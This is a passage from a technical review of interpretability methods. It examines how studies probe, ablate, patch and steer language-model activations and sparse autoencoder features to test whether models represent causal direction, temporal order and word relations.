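Ding and Zhang next asked whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the direction that separates the paired questions. They took the difference between the two activations in each ordinary pair, found the direction along which these differences are largest, and removed it from the activations at layer 27. They used KL divergence to measure how far apart the model's next-token predictions were for the two questions in a pair. On 30 pairs, removing the direction cut this divergence by 96.3%.

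Some of that drop is built in. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, and v a direction of length 1. Removing v from both activations takes away this share of the total squared difference:

S(v) = Σ (v · dᵢ)² / Σ |dᵢ|²

Ding and Zhang removed the top singular direction of the differences, which is by definition the v with the largest S(v). On the pairs used to fit it, removing any other single direction would not shrink the differences more.

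The size of S depends on how similar the differences are. Suppose each difference is the sum of a part of length 3 shared by all pairs and a part of length 1 unique to that pair, with all these parts at right angles to one another. Each difference then has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10, and removing the shared direction removes 90% of the total. This would happen whether the shared part represented causal direction, noun order or question format.

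For small differences, the KL divergence is roughly a quadratic function of d:

KL ≈ ½ dᵀ F d

Here F is a matrix that describes how strongly the predictions respond to each direction. If they responded equally to all directions, the divergence would fall by exactly S, and a fall of 96.3% would mean that 3.7% of the squared difference remained, or about 19% of the length of the difference. Real predictions respond more to some directions than to others, so S is only an estimate of the fall, but it is still the natural figure to report next to the 96.3%. Layer 27 is also the model's last layer, so little computation remains between the activation and the prediction.

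The controls are less reassuring than they seem:

| What was removed | Change in the divergence |
|---|---|
| direction fitted to ordinary pairs | −96.3% |
| direction fitted to nonsense pairs | −31.7% |
| everything that linearly predicts the label (a method called LEACE) | −21.6% |
| random direction | +0.7% |

The random direction is a weak control because, in this model's 3,584 dimensions, it removes only about 0.03% of the squared difference on average.

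The nonsense pairs also state causal relations, although Ding and Zhang treat the direction fitted to them as a control that should fail. If the model had one general direction for "the question matches the stated cause", fitting on either set of pairs should give nearly the same vector, and removing either vector should have nearly the same effect. The gap between 31.7% and 96.3% suggests that the direction fitted to ordinary pairs depends a good deal on their real-world content.

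The LEACE result is odd in a similar way. If the label was whether the question was forward or reversed, most of the difference in the model's predictions came from information that a linear probe doesn't use. The direction with the large effect may not represent the property that the probe predicted with high accuracy.

A more informative test would fit the direction on some event pairs and measure the drop on others, then repeat the procedure with pairs that differ only in how the question is worded. If the drop were just as large for the reworded pairs, a drop of 96% would not be evidence that the direction encodes causal relations.

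### Pushing the direction and patching the whole state

Removing the direction had a large effect, but shifting activations along it had almost none. When Ding and Zhang set each activation's value along the direction to the average for ordinary items, accuracy on items that contradict common sense rose from 50.0% to 51.2%. Setting it two standard deviations above that average gave 48.7%.

Accuracy is a poor measure for this test. The push sends every item the same way, but some items need a yes and others a no, so even a direction with full control over the answer would fix some items and break others. The share of yes answers is more informative. It rose from 67.5% to 71.3% with the stronger push, which is only 3 items out of 80. The direction therefore does not control the answer, at least over this range. (The first push was also small, because the averages for the two kinds of item are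 only about half a standard deviation apart.)

Patching the whole activation seemed to work much better. Ding and Zhang took 42 items that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and replaced the last token's activation at layer 27 with one from an ordinary item the model had answered correctly. The two items nearly always had the same type of causal structure.

| Activation patched in | Items corrected |
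|---|---|
| the item's own activation | 0 of 42 |
| the average difference between donors and recipients, added on | 8 of 42 |
| a random other item's activation | 13 of 42 |
| a matched ordinary item's activation | 24 of 42 |

The paper interprets the 24 corrections (57%) as evidence that the donor's activation carries enough information to produce the right answer. The activation does carry enough, but layer 27 is the last layer, so the patch reproduces the donor's answer. An item therefore counts as corrected whenever the donor's answer happens to be the one it needs.

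The 24 and the 13 therefore both count matching answers. The random donors gave the recipient's right answer less often than the matched donors did, possibly because their mix of yes and no answers was different. Repeating the experiment at earlier layers would be more useful, with donors whose answers match the recipient's right answer in half the cases.

### New templates and held-out families

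Ding and Zhang also tested whether the probe still works when the questions are reworded, which bears more directly on what it represents. They asked the same questions in five templates, including a short one, a passive one and one in Chinese. Probes trained and tested on the same template had an accuracy of at least 0.96. When they trained on one template and tested on another, average accuracy fell to 0.672, and some combinations were at chance.

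| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| original | short | 0.956 |
| original | passive | 0.838 |
| passive | original | 0.500 |
| short | passive | 0.500 |
| indirect | Chinese | 0.450 |

The 0.838 is evidence that the probe learned more than the order of the two nouns, if the passive template names the effect before the cause, as English passives do. A probe that had learned only that order should have been wrong on most passive questions. But if the probes had found a representation of causal direction that did not depend on wording, the one trained on passive questions should also have worked on the original ones, and it was right only half the time.

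The probe also transferred to CounterBench, a similar benchmark whose nonsense names rule out knowledge of the real world as an explanation. Its accuracies on two sets of questions were 0.844 and 0.913 at layer 24, which Ding and Zhang picked because transfer was best there. At layer 16, which they used for many of their other tests, the accuracies were 0.506 and 0.606.

Because of the problem with the question format, Ding and Zhang rest their claim mainly on six further controlled families of 24 items each. One thing directly causes the other in two of the families but not in the other four, where, for example, the two things share a common cause or merely occur together. The probe was right on every item for Qwen2.5-14B.

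On the best-controlled items, the probe and the model's answers were both always correct. These items therefore don't support the study's main claim, that there is a gap between what the model represents and what it answers. The probe also used layer 48, the model's last layer, where the activation already determines the answer. Because every answer was correct, the probe could have been correct just by detecting the answer.

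The probe did worse on an earlier version of these controls, which had 20 items per group. It classified all of the common-cause items and 55% of the correlation-only items as direct causes, which Ding and Zhang attribute to ambiguous templates. It did well on two other groups in that test. It still identified direct causes after Ding and Zhang removed the causal verbs, and it classified items correctly when they added "causes" against the evidence, so it detects more than the presence of a causal word.

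In the hardest test, Ding and Zhang trained the probe without any items from two closely matched families, one with a direct cause and one with a common cause. The probe's accuracy on the direct-cause family fell to 0.083 (2 of 24 items), although the model answered all 24 correctly.

Guessing would give about 12 out of 24, so the probe was following a rule that fails on the new family. It may have learned to recognise a single template. With those two families removed, only one of the four remaining training families had a direct cause, so a probe could fit the training data perfectly by accepting that family's template and rejecting everything else. Such a probe would reject nearly every item in the new family, as this one did.

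The same rule could explain a successful hold-out test, in which Ding and Zhang trained a probe on three families and tested it on three others, where it scored 1.000. None of the three test families had a direct cause, so a probe that rejected every unfamiliar template would also have scored 1.000. To exclude this explanation, a hold-out test needs several templates for each answer in the training data and unfamiliar templates for both answers in the test data.

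## Studies of how models encode temporal order

"The lights failed on Tuesday, after the alarm rang on Monday" has three properties that researchers call temporal. It mentions the lights first, the alarm rang before they failed, and each event has a date. A model component that encodes any of these could be mistaken for a representation of time, but before-and-after pairs should isolate only the order in which the events happened.

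Most recent work on the internals of text models concerns position in the text or dates. One exception is the contrast between "then" and "previously" in Miao and Kan's corpus, which reverses the order of events while keeping the order of mention fixed. However, the connective always changes along with the order of events.

### Where a passage stood in a long text

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 a long document followed by two 50-word segments from it, and asked which segment had appeared first. The main document was the novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the model both did better the farther apart the segments were, and were right at least 70% of the time on distant ones. People who had recently finished the book showed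 a similar pattern.

To find where the models encode this information, the researchers used a document of 60,000 random English nouns. It has no plot, so its segments differ systematically only in position. For each attention head, they averaged the activations over each segment and found the direction along which these averages varied most. They then tested whether the same direction ordered segments correctly in a House of Commons transcript and in four shuffled versions of the novel.

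The researchers measured each segment twice, when the model first read it and when it reappeared in the question. In each model, one attention head stood out for encoding segment order along the same direction both times: L8H11 (layer 8, head 11) in the 8B model and L14H21 in the 70B model. When a segment reappears, this head attends back to the first occurrence and retrieves the position code stored there. Removing the direction from the head's output at the repeated segments cut accuracy by 10 to 15%, to near chance. In the 8B model, amplifying this direction by a factor of 1.75 raised accuracy by up to 9%.

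The code also remained when they switched off the 8B model's built-in position signal, and an untrained model had little of it. The model therefore seems to learn the code during training.

The direction encodes position in the text rather than chronology, since the nouns used to find it describe no sequence of events. Results on shuffled novels also support this. Pink and colleagues split the text into blocks of four sentences and rearranged them at random, and the models judged the order of the shuffled text about as well as that of the original. Shuffling often puts a late scene before an early one, so a model that relied on the story's chronology would have done much worse.

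Calling this code temporal makes sense in memory research, which asks when a reader encountered something. A dataset of before-and-after pairs, however, has to separate text position from event time. The two are easy to confuse in ordinary stories. In Sakhawat and colleagues' narratives, a perfect readout of text position would also give the correct order of events for about three quarters of the pairs.

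However, L8H11 may be a poor target for experiments on single sentences. In a small follow-up, the researchers had the 8B model put four segments in order and scored it by rank correlation, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the head lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.11 in a 25,000-word text, but only from 0.63 to 0.54 in a 500-word one. A long story with flashbacks would be a better test, because a passage late in the text can describe an event that happened before those near the start.

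*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which looks for upcoming story events in models' hidden states, has the same limitation. It numbers events in the order the story tells them and regenerates any story whose numbering departs from that order. Its results therefore cannot separate the next event in the text from the next event in time.

### Facts found by order of mention

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) studies order of mention directly. Each prompt lists facts, such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", followed by a question about what one of the people eats. Zhou recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt and measured how it changed when the question switched from the first fact to the second. Zhou calls the average of this change over many lists the ordinal vector.

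This vector does not stand for Bob, because it reversed when the two facts traded places. The vectors from the two arrangements had cosine similarities of −0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B, −0.82 in Gemma-3-4B and −0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The vectors also worked on new lists. Zhou calculated one vector for each change of place in a list of four facts, such as from first to third, and added it to questions about lists with different names and foods. Qwen then answered with the fact at the intended place in 84.1% of cases, Gemma in 53.9% and Llama in 36.2%. With random vectors of the same length, the models did so in at most 0.01% of cases.

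The place is a count of facts, not names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. After a question about someone like Carol, the activation was closer to the typical activation for the fact's place than for the name's place in at least 96% of cases in every model. The place also isn't mainly a count of tokens, at least in Qwen. When Zhou added filler text, Qwen's answers followed the number of facts more often than the distance in tokens, by 72 percentage points. The gap was smaller in the other two models.

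Models may be especially likely to rely on position in short minimal pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that position explains well how models retrieve items from a text with two or three groups of items, but not from a text with many. The paper therefore proposes additional mechanisms, including one that looks up the name in the question. A sentence with only two events is close to the case in which position best explains retrieval.

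### What the before-and-after sentences would decide

Zhou's facts include no times, so a reader might assume that Alice ate first because the text mentions her first. The ordinal vector could therefore represent an assumed order of events instead of the order of mention. The eight-sentence design can distinguish these two possibilities.

This test replaces the alarm with Alice eating the apple and the lights with Bob eating the pear. Alarms ring and lights fail in most texts, so a model could guess the answers to questions about the original sentences. Each sentence in the prompt is followed by a question about either what Alice ate or what Bob ate. The researcher subtracts the activation for the Alice question from the activation for the Bob question, then computes the cosine similarity between this difference and the ordinal vector from first to second.

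If the vector represents order of mention, the cosine should be positive whenever the sentence mentions Alice first. If it represents event time, the cosine should be positive whenever Alice ate first. The two predictions differ on sentences 3 to 6:

| | Sentence | Cosine if order of mention | Cosine if event time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Alice ate the apple after Bob ate the pear. | positive | negative |
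| 4 | Bob ate the pear after Alice ate the apple. | negative | positive |
| 5 | Before Bob ate the pear, Alice ate the apple. | negative | positive |
| 6 | Before Alice ate the apple, Bob ate the pear. | positive | negative |

The other four sentences mention the events in chronological order, so both readings predict positive cosines for 1 and 8 and negative cosines for 2 and 7. These sentences are still useful as a check. If their cosines are near zero, the model probably does not represent the two clauses as separate facts, and sentences 3 to 6 cannot show which reading is correct.

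Zhou's evidence favours order of mention, which would make a chronological-order feature hard to identify. Suppose the question is "Who ate first?" and the model finds the answer by its place in the text. The earlier event is mentioned first in sentences 1, 2, 7 and 8 and second in the other four. The activation after the question would then split the eight sentences exactly as a feature for chronological text would.

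Changing the question to "Who ate last?" distinguishes a feature that encodes the position of the right answer from one that encodes whether the text is chronological. The change switches the position of the right answer in every sentence, so a position feature should reverse. A chronology feature should stay the same, because whether the text is chronological doesn't depend on the question.

### Sounds and video frames

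In *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, Primus and Widmer (2026) made pairs of 10-second recordings with the same two sounds in opposite orders. They asked three models, AF-Next, MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, whether one sound occurred before or after the other. Because the order is in the audio, it can be reversed without changing the wording of the prompt.

They then patched activations from one recording's run into the other's. In early layers, patching the audio tokens changed the models' preference between "before" and "after". In middle layers, patching only the names of the sounds in the question had a substantial effect, and in later layers the final token had the largest effect of any single token. Information about when each sound occurred had evidently moved from the audio tokens to the sound's name.

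To extract an order direction, they used 30-second recordings that each contained a single sound, and asked the model only whether that sound was present. They grouped the recordings into 2.5-second intervals by when the sound occurred. At the sound's name, they subtracted the typical activation for that kind of sound, then averaged the results within each group. The averages formed a curve running from early to late. The curve cannot come from a detector for the words "before" and "after", because the question contained neither.

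Next, using real household recordings, the researchers pushed the name of the first sound in the question towards one end of the curve. A push towards the late end made "after" more likely, and a push towards the early end made "before" more likely. When the push opposed the model's original answer, it flipped the answer in 82% of cases for AF-Next, 84.2% for MOSS-Audio and 70.7% for Qwen3-Omni.

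Answers that already agreed with the direction of steering stayed the same in 99.5% of cases. This figure covers only answers that steering should have reinforced, many of which were already close to certain, so it is not evidence that steering leaves unrelated answers unchanged.

A random push would be a more useful comparison. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one for left and right in images in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, whose method Primus and Widmer adapted. Their location directions reversed about 64% of answers in the median model, but random vectors of the same length reversed 29.5%. Primus and Widmer give no such baseline for sounds, so some of their flips could come from disruption alone. But disruption would not easily explain why opposite pushes moved the answers in opposite directions.

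Because the prompt is identical for both recordings, order of mention, connective and tense cannot explain the difference between them. This holds only if the prompt does not describe the recording. In *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding*, Kulkarni, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) asked Audio-Flamingo-3 which of four sounds started first. It was right 60% of the time with the audio alone, 72% with a written caption alone and 67% with both. A caption could therefore reintroduce order of mention as a cue.

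Audio does not fully remove the position confound, because in every ordinary recording, sounds that happen earlier also enter the model earlier. Such recordings have no equivalent of "after", which lets a sentence mention the later event first.

In recordings of different lengths, a sound's place on the curve followed its relative position (halfway through, for example) better than its absolute time. For AF-Next, relative position explained 43% of the variation and absolute time 19%, and the other two models showed similar gaps. The code on the sound names therefore isn't simply a count of seconds from the start, although relative position is still position in the input.

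The code is also coarse. At best, a classifier-like readout of the names' activations missed a sound's midpoint by about 3.5 to 4 seconds. Always guessing the middle of a 30-second recording would miss by about 7.5 seconds if the sounds were evenly spread. Steering did not reliably shift the models' estimates of when a sound began, so exact timing probably depends on something other than this code.

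Kang and colleagues found a similar early-to-late direction in video models, and steering along it also changed answers about "before" and "after". They reversed the order of events by reversing the frames, so event time and input position again changed together.

Written sentences could separate input position from event time in the same audio models. A prompt could give the sentence "The alarm rang after the lights failed" and then ask about the alarm. The activation at "alarm" in the question should fall near the early end of the curve if the curve represents input position, and near the late end if it represents event time. The predictions are reversed for "The lights failed after the alarm rang".

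### Dates and tense

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, identified "temporal heads" that models use for prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was". Disabling two of them in Llama 2 lowered the average probability of the right answer from 29.7% to 25.6%. These prompts test recall of dated facts, which does not require comparing two events, so the result is not evidence about how models order events.

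Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, gave four models minimal pairs of prompts in which only the year changes, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They copied the activation at the end of the subject's name from one prompt (the donor) into the other (the recipient). This raised the score of the answer for the donor's year, lowered the score of the answer for the recipient's year, and barely affected answers for other years.

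To test whether that result reflects a general timeline inside the model, with each year at its own point, Niwa and colleagues estimated the average effect of a change of year from other subjects and added that instead. It recovered at most about a quarter of the effect. Most of what the year changes is therefore specific to the subject, such as which team Ronaldo played for, and would be of little use for ordering two unrelated events.

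A model could order well-known events by recalling their dates and comparing them, but some models can recall the dates and still fail to compare them correctly. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 were right only about half the time when asked whether one historical event happened before another, although the study found that models could date the events. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) reports that GPT-5, a stronger model, ordered lists of known events without error when it used medium or high reasoning effort. The alarm and the lights have no dates to recall, so a model has to get their order from the sentence.

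Tense can also be confused with event order. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) finds directions for tense and aspect and uses them to control the grammar of generated sentences. Such a direction could be mistaken for an order feature on any pairs that do not keep both verbs in the simple past.

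## Testing whether a sparse feature follows the relation or a word

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary often has 16,000 or more features, so a search for one that marks which event came first will nearly always return something. It is harder to find out whether that feature follows the order of events, the word "before", or a phrase from one sentence. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the event pairs into two groups before looking at any feature.
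2. On the first group, select the features whose activity changes most when the relation reverses.
3. On the second group, score each selected feature for the relation and for every surface cue.
4. Change the feature's value inside the model and check whether the answers change as a relation feature predicts.

A feature has a separate value at every token, but the scores are computed from one number per sentence. To get that number, one can add the same question after every sentence and read the feature at the same token of that question. This is better than taking the feature's maximum over the sentence, which can come from "before" in one sentence and from the final period in another.

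### Scores for three invented features

Suppose the search on the eight alarm sentences returns three features like the hypothetical units described earlier, but with an activation of 4 instead of 1. Their contrasts are then four times as large:

| The feature is active on | Relation contrast | Connective contrast | Each of the other five | Share of variation that follows the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
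| every sentence with "before" | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| every sentence where the alarm rang first | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| sentence 1 only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14% |

The first pattern shows that the feature does not represent event order. The feature may still matter to the model, which needs the connective to work out the order. The second pattern justifies further tests, but a feature that detects the phrases "before the lights" or "after the alarm" would produce the same scores.

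The third feature supports no general claim, yet its relation contrast is above zero and could easily be larger, because features differ in scale. If its activation on sentence 1 were 40, its relation contrast would be 10, more than twice that of the alarm-first feature, and a search that ranked features by relation contrast alone would rank it first.

Dividing by the spread of the activations removes the effect of scale but doesn't solve the problem. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. The one-sentence feature averages 1 on the alarm-first sentences and 0 on the others, with a pooled standard deviation of 1.41, so d = 0.71 at any scale. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Only the other contrasts, which are all as big as the relation contrast, show that the feature doesn't follow the relation.

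A feature can also be more specific than a relation but more general than a single sentence. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) scores autoencoder features against concepts that pair a word with a grammatical position, such as "actor" as the subject. In the alarm set, a feature for "alarm" as the subject of the main clause would have a contrast of 4 for that property and 0 for the relation.

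### Scoring on new events

The alarm-first feature has nothing to respond to in a sentence about a kettle and a doorbell, so testing on held-out event pairs requires a property that applies to any events. Two such properties are chronological order and whether the event named in a question was the earlier one.

To test for the second property, a researcher can add "When did the alarm ring?" to each sentence and measure the feature's activation at "alarm". A general feature should be active there on sentences 1, 4, 5 and 8. With "When did the lights fail?", it should be active at "lights" on the other four. The same rule applies to the kettle and the doorbell, and it fixes the sign of the relation, which is otherwise arbitrary for each pair. Primus and Widmer found an order code at the names of sounds in audio models, so the event nouns are a reasonable place to look.

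### Switching a feature off and injecting it

A feature is necessary for an answer to the extent that switching it off weakens the answer. It is sufficient to the extent that injecting it into neutral text produces the answer. Both edits use the same formula:

x_new = x + (z_new − z) d

Here x is the model's activation, z is the feature's value, and d is the direction the autoencoder adds per unit of the feature. Switching the feature off means setting z_new to 0, and injecting it here means setting z_new to 4.

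Neutral text must mention both events without giving their order, for example "The alarm rang and the lights failed, in an order nobody recorded." A second version mentions the lights first. After the question "Which happened first?", the three invented features lead to different predictions:

| Feature | Effect of switching it off | Effect of injecting it |
|---|---|---|
| "before" | weakens the right answer on all four "before" sentences | favours whichever event the text mentions first |
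| alarm rang first | weakens "alarm" on the four sentences where it is right | favours "alarm" in both texts |
| sentence 1 only | changes sentence 1 at most | unclear |

Switching off either of the first two features would cause errors on four of the eight sentences. Average accuracy therefore can't show whether a feature follows a word or the relation, but which sentences the model gets wrong can.

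Necessity alone is an especially weak test, because features defined as word detectors also pass it. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to one word and its variants. In 178 of the 208 combinations of layer, model and autoencoder they tested, switching such features off lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than switching off comparable features did.

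Most autoencoder features cannot have negative activations, so the model's representation of event order may be split across two features, one for alarm-first and one for lights-first. Reversing the relation then requires switching one off and the other on. Editing only one may leave the model with no information about the order or with contradictory information.

### Values that occur in real text

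The size of an injection also affects the result. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) retested two published features that are supposed to mark whether a model knows an entity, such as a film or a basketball player. A strong push along the unknown-entity feature raised the share of questions that Gemma 2 2B declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature to a high value that it reaches on ordinary prompts raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

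They then copied values between matched prompts, as patching does between the two sentences of a minimal pair. The table's first column of figures gives the share of the natural difference in behaviour that appeared when they inserted the other prompt's value. The second gives the share that disappeared when they removed it. The last two rows are the published features.

| What they edited | Installed | Removed |
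|---|---|---|
| 147 features for subject-verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 95% | 95% |
| direction for known or unknown, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| direction for known or unknown, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |

None of the four effects for the published features was clearly different from zero. The agreement result shows that the method can give high scores, although that result comes from 147 features at six sites, while the entity results test one feature at a time. The Llama direction was nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, perhaps because other components carried the same information. The Gemma direction showed the opposite pattern, so the two tests rank the models in opposite orders, which a researcher who ran only one of them would miss.

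Minimal pairs make this kind of test easy because the experimenter can set the feature in sentence 2 to its value on sentence 1, without having to choose an intervention strength.

A feature that detects a property well may not be good for changing the model's behaviour. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared six ways of constructing a feature for a chosen concept across 15 tasks and ten models. Features built from activation values were best at detection, and features built from gradients were best at changing the output. The two scores are worth reporting separately. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes a study that did this, using minimal-contrast and counterfactual sentences to score linguistic features on both.

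### What the autoencoder fails to reconstruct

An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly. The remainder is the error term:

e = x − x̂

where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. The editing formula above leaves e in place, which is also how *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) edits grammatical features. The alternative is to change the feature and pass on only the new reconstruction. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) does this and points out that the result then reflects both the edit and the reconstruction error. A run with the reconstruction and no edit gives the right baseline for that method.

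A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error may contain the relation itself. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. Pure noise would not be predictable this way, so the dictionaries were consistently missing some directions. The model may still represent event order in one of those directions even if no feature in the dictionary follows it.

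A high reconstruction score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has captured the difference between two paired sentences. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), an autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations, but about 99.9% of that variance lay along a single direction created by a few extremely large values. Outside that direction, the autoencoder left 33% of the variance unexplained, and the difference between two alarm sentences could be mostly in that unexplained part.

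For minimal pairs, a more useful figure compares the errors on the two sentences:

missing share = |e₁ − e₂|² / |x₁ − x₂|²

If the squared distance is 10 between the two activations and 4 between the two errors, the missing share is 0.4. A direct test is to replace the recipient's error with the donor's while keeping the recipient's reconstruction. If the answer changes, the dictionary has missed something that the model uses to answer. A result from Che and Li shows why this check matters. Asking about an entity by its common name instead of a rare one raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-entity feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points, so the information was at that site but not in the published feature.

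Delisle and Tan also found that features with large effects may be artifacts of a particular training run. They trained autoencoders several times on the same data and ranked the features by how much damage resulted from switching each one off. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features drawn at random. Several features had jointly reconstructed the dominant direction, and how they divided it varied between runs. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, at least 73% of the top features recurred. A candidate relation feature should therefore also appear in a second autoencoder.

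### "Reasoning features" that respond to a few tokens

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did the most thorough search for features that have abstract labels, such as "reasoning", but respond to particular words. Earlier studies had found "reasoning features" by comparing written-out reasoning with other text, but the two also differ in vocabulary, since reasoning often contains "wait", "but" and "let".

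Ma and colleagues selected candidates in the same way. They split two collections of reasoning text and one of general web text into 64-token pieces, then kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d. In the main experiments, the average d of these features was between 0.675 and 1.043. The invented feature that is active on a single alarm sentence has a d of 0.71, which falls within that range.

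They next found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three at the start of a passage, and recorded the one with the largest effect.

The experiments covered 22 configurations, which varied in model, layer, dataset and method of ranking features. In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features became significantly more active, counting effects as small as d = 0.2. Between 23% and 66% showed large effects (d of at least 0.8). In the other eight configurations, between 43% and 96% of candidates responded.

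In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, injecting tokens closed 94% of the gap in mean feature activation between web text and reasoning text, but only 36% of the gap in median activation. Large changes in some features may therefore account for much of the change in the mean. The comparison text contained no inserted tokens, so part of the effect could come from disrupting the passage. Inserting unrelated tokens into that text would measure that part.

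The features that did not respond to injected tokens went through a second test. Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what each feature detected, based on texts that activated it, and then wrote two kinds of counterexample. These were texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning but should leave the feature inactive. A text without reasoning counted if it reached half of the feature's maximum activation on the reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5%.

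One feature responded to words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text. It was highly active on instructions for packing fragile china, but not on a paraphrased arithmetic explanation that avoided those words. None of the 248 features tested this way met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature.

Gemini had up to ten rounds to write candidates, with five new ones of each kind per round, and the search ended after three successes of each kind. A useful but imperfect feature could easily fail this test, so the zero result is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of the counterexamples are also debatable, since planning to wrap plates separately involves some reasoning. Running features with known meanings through the same test would show how often it rejects good ones.

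Ma and colleagues also steered the model with three features by adding twice each feature's maximum activation. Accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They treat this as supplementary evidence, and Che and Li's results suggest that such large interventions reveal little about normal computation.

### Why sparsity may favour word cues

An autoencoder pays a penalty for every feature it uses, and Ma and colleagues argue that this favours stable word cues over the behaviour that accompanies them. In their simplified model, an activation on reasoning text has two parts:

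h = a v₁ + b g

The first part is a cue of fixed size a along one direction, such as the presence of the word "wait". The second part has a typical size of b and varies at random across k − 1 other directions, because people can phrase the same reasoning in many ways. The penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every coordinate and sets anything smaller than that amount to zero.

For example, suppose a and b are both 1 and the penalty subtracts 0.3. This leaves the cue with a size of 0.7. If the second part spreads over 4 directions, each coordinate is typically about 0.5, and 35% of that part's squared length remains on average. If it spreads over 100 directions, each coordinate is typically about 0.1, and only 0.04% remains. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected remainder shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. They also prove a similar limit for autoencoders that keep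 only a fixed number of features.

However, the random part averages to zero, so all reasoning texts in this model share only the cue. The proof therefore doesn't cover a model with one stable direction for reasoning itself, because the penalty would preserve that direction just as it preserves the cue. Event order could well be such a case, since it has only two values in the alarm sentences and a single direction can represent both.

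Ma and colleagues use the argument to motivate their tests and do not claim that it describes how autoencoders train. They also limit their conclusions to single features selected by comparing activations. A feature might respond to both a cue and the reasoning, or many features together might represent reasoning.

In a side result, the researchers found that, for the two Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features from one reasoning collection were also in the top 100 from the other. Many candidates were evidently specific to the texts used to find them, which supports testing on separate data.

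### Relations between words

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) looked for relations rather than a style of text, though only relations between word meanings. They used 1,000 word pairs each for synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (more general terms, as "animal" is for "dog") and hyponyms (more specific terms, as "beagle" is for "dog"), plus 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together". No word appeared in both the training and test data.

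A probe that chose among the five categories worked best on Llama 3.1 8B, where its accuracy at the best layer was 98% for antonyms, 84% for hyponyms, 75% for hypernyms and 74% for synonyms.

The researchers then reversed the order of the words. If A is a hypernym of B, then B is a hyponym of A, so the right answer changes. This reversal is the study's closest parallel to swapping cause and effect.

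| Pairs | Model | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypernyms | Pythia-70M | 69% | 60% |
| hypernyms | GPT-2 | 71% | 63% |
| hypernyms | Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 81% |
| hyponyms | Pythia-70M | 67% | 43% |
| hyponyms | GPT-2 | 74% | 45% |
| hyponyms | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 65% |

A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer to both versions of a pair and could be right on only one of them, so its accuracies on the two versions could add up to at most 100%. For Llama's hyponym pairs, the measured accuracies add up to 154%. If both figures come from the same layer, the probe was right on both versions of at least 54% of the pairs. For Pythia, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 10%.

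Diera and Scherp conclude that models represent hyponymy less robustly than hypernymy. But the right answer for a reversed hyponym pair is "hypernym", so the 65% score measures how well the probe recognises hypernymy in pairs from the hyponym set. The lower score could come from the words in that set or from a weakness in recognising hypernyms.

The sparse-feature experiments ranked each relation's features by their weight in a probe and edited the top 256 in Llama, or the top 296 in the smaller GPT-2 and Pythia. Injecting Llama's features into unrelated pairs switched the probe's prediction to the intended relation in 66% to 79% of cases, after subtracting the cases that already favoured it. Switching the features off made the probe stop predicting the correct relation in 24% to 62% of cases. Injection shifted at most 9% of cases in GPT-2 and 25% in Pythia.

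Equally large random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect. But this control is easy to beat, because the researchers measured the effect on the same kind of probe that they had used to choose the features:

change in the probe's score = Σ wᵢ × (change in zᵢ)

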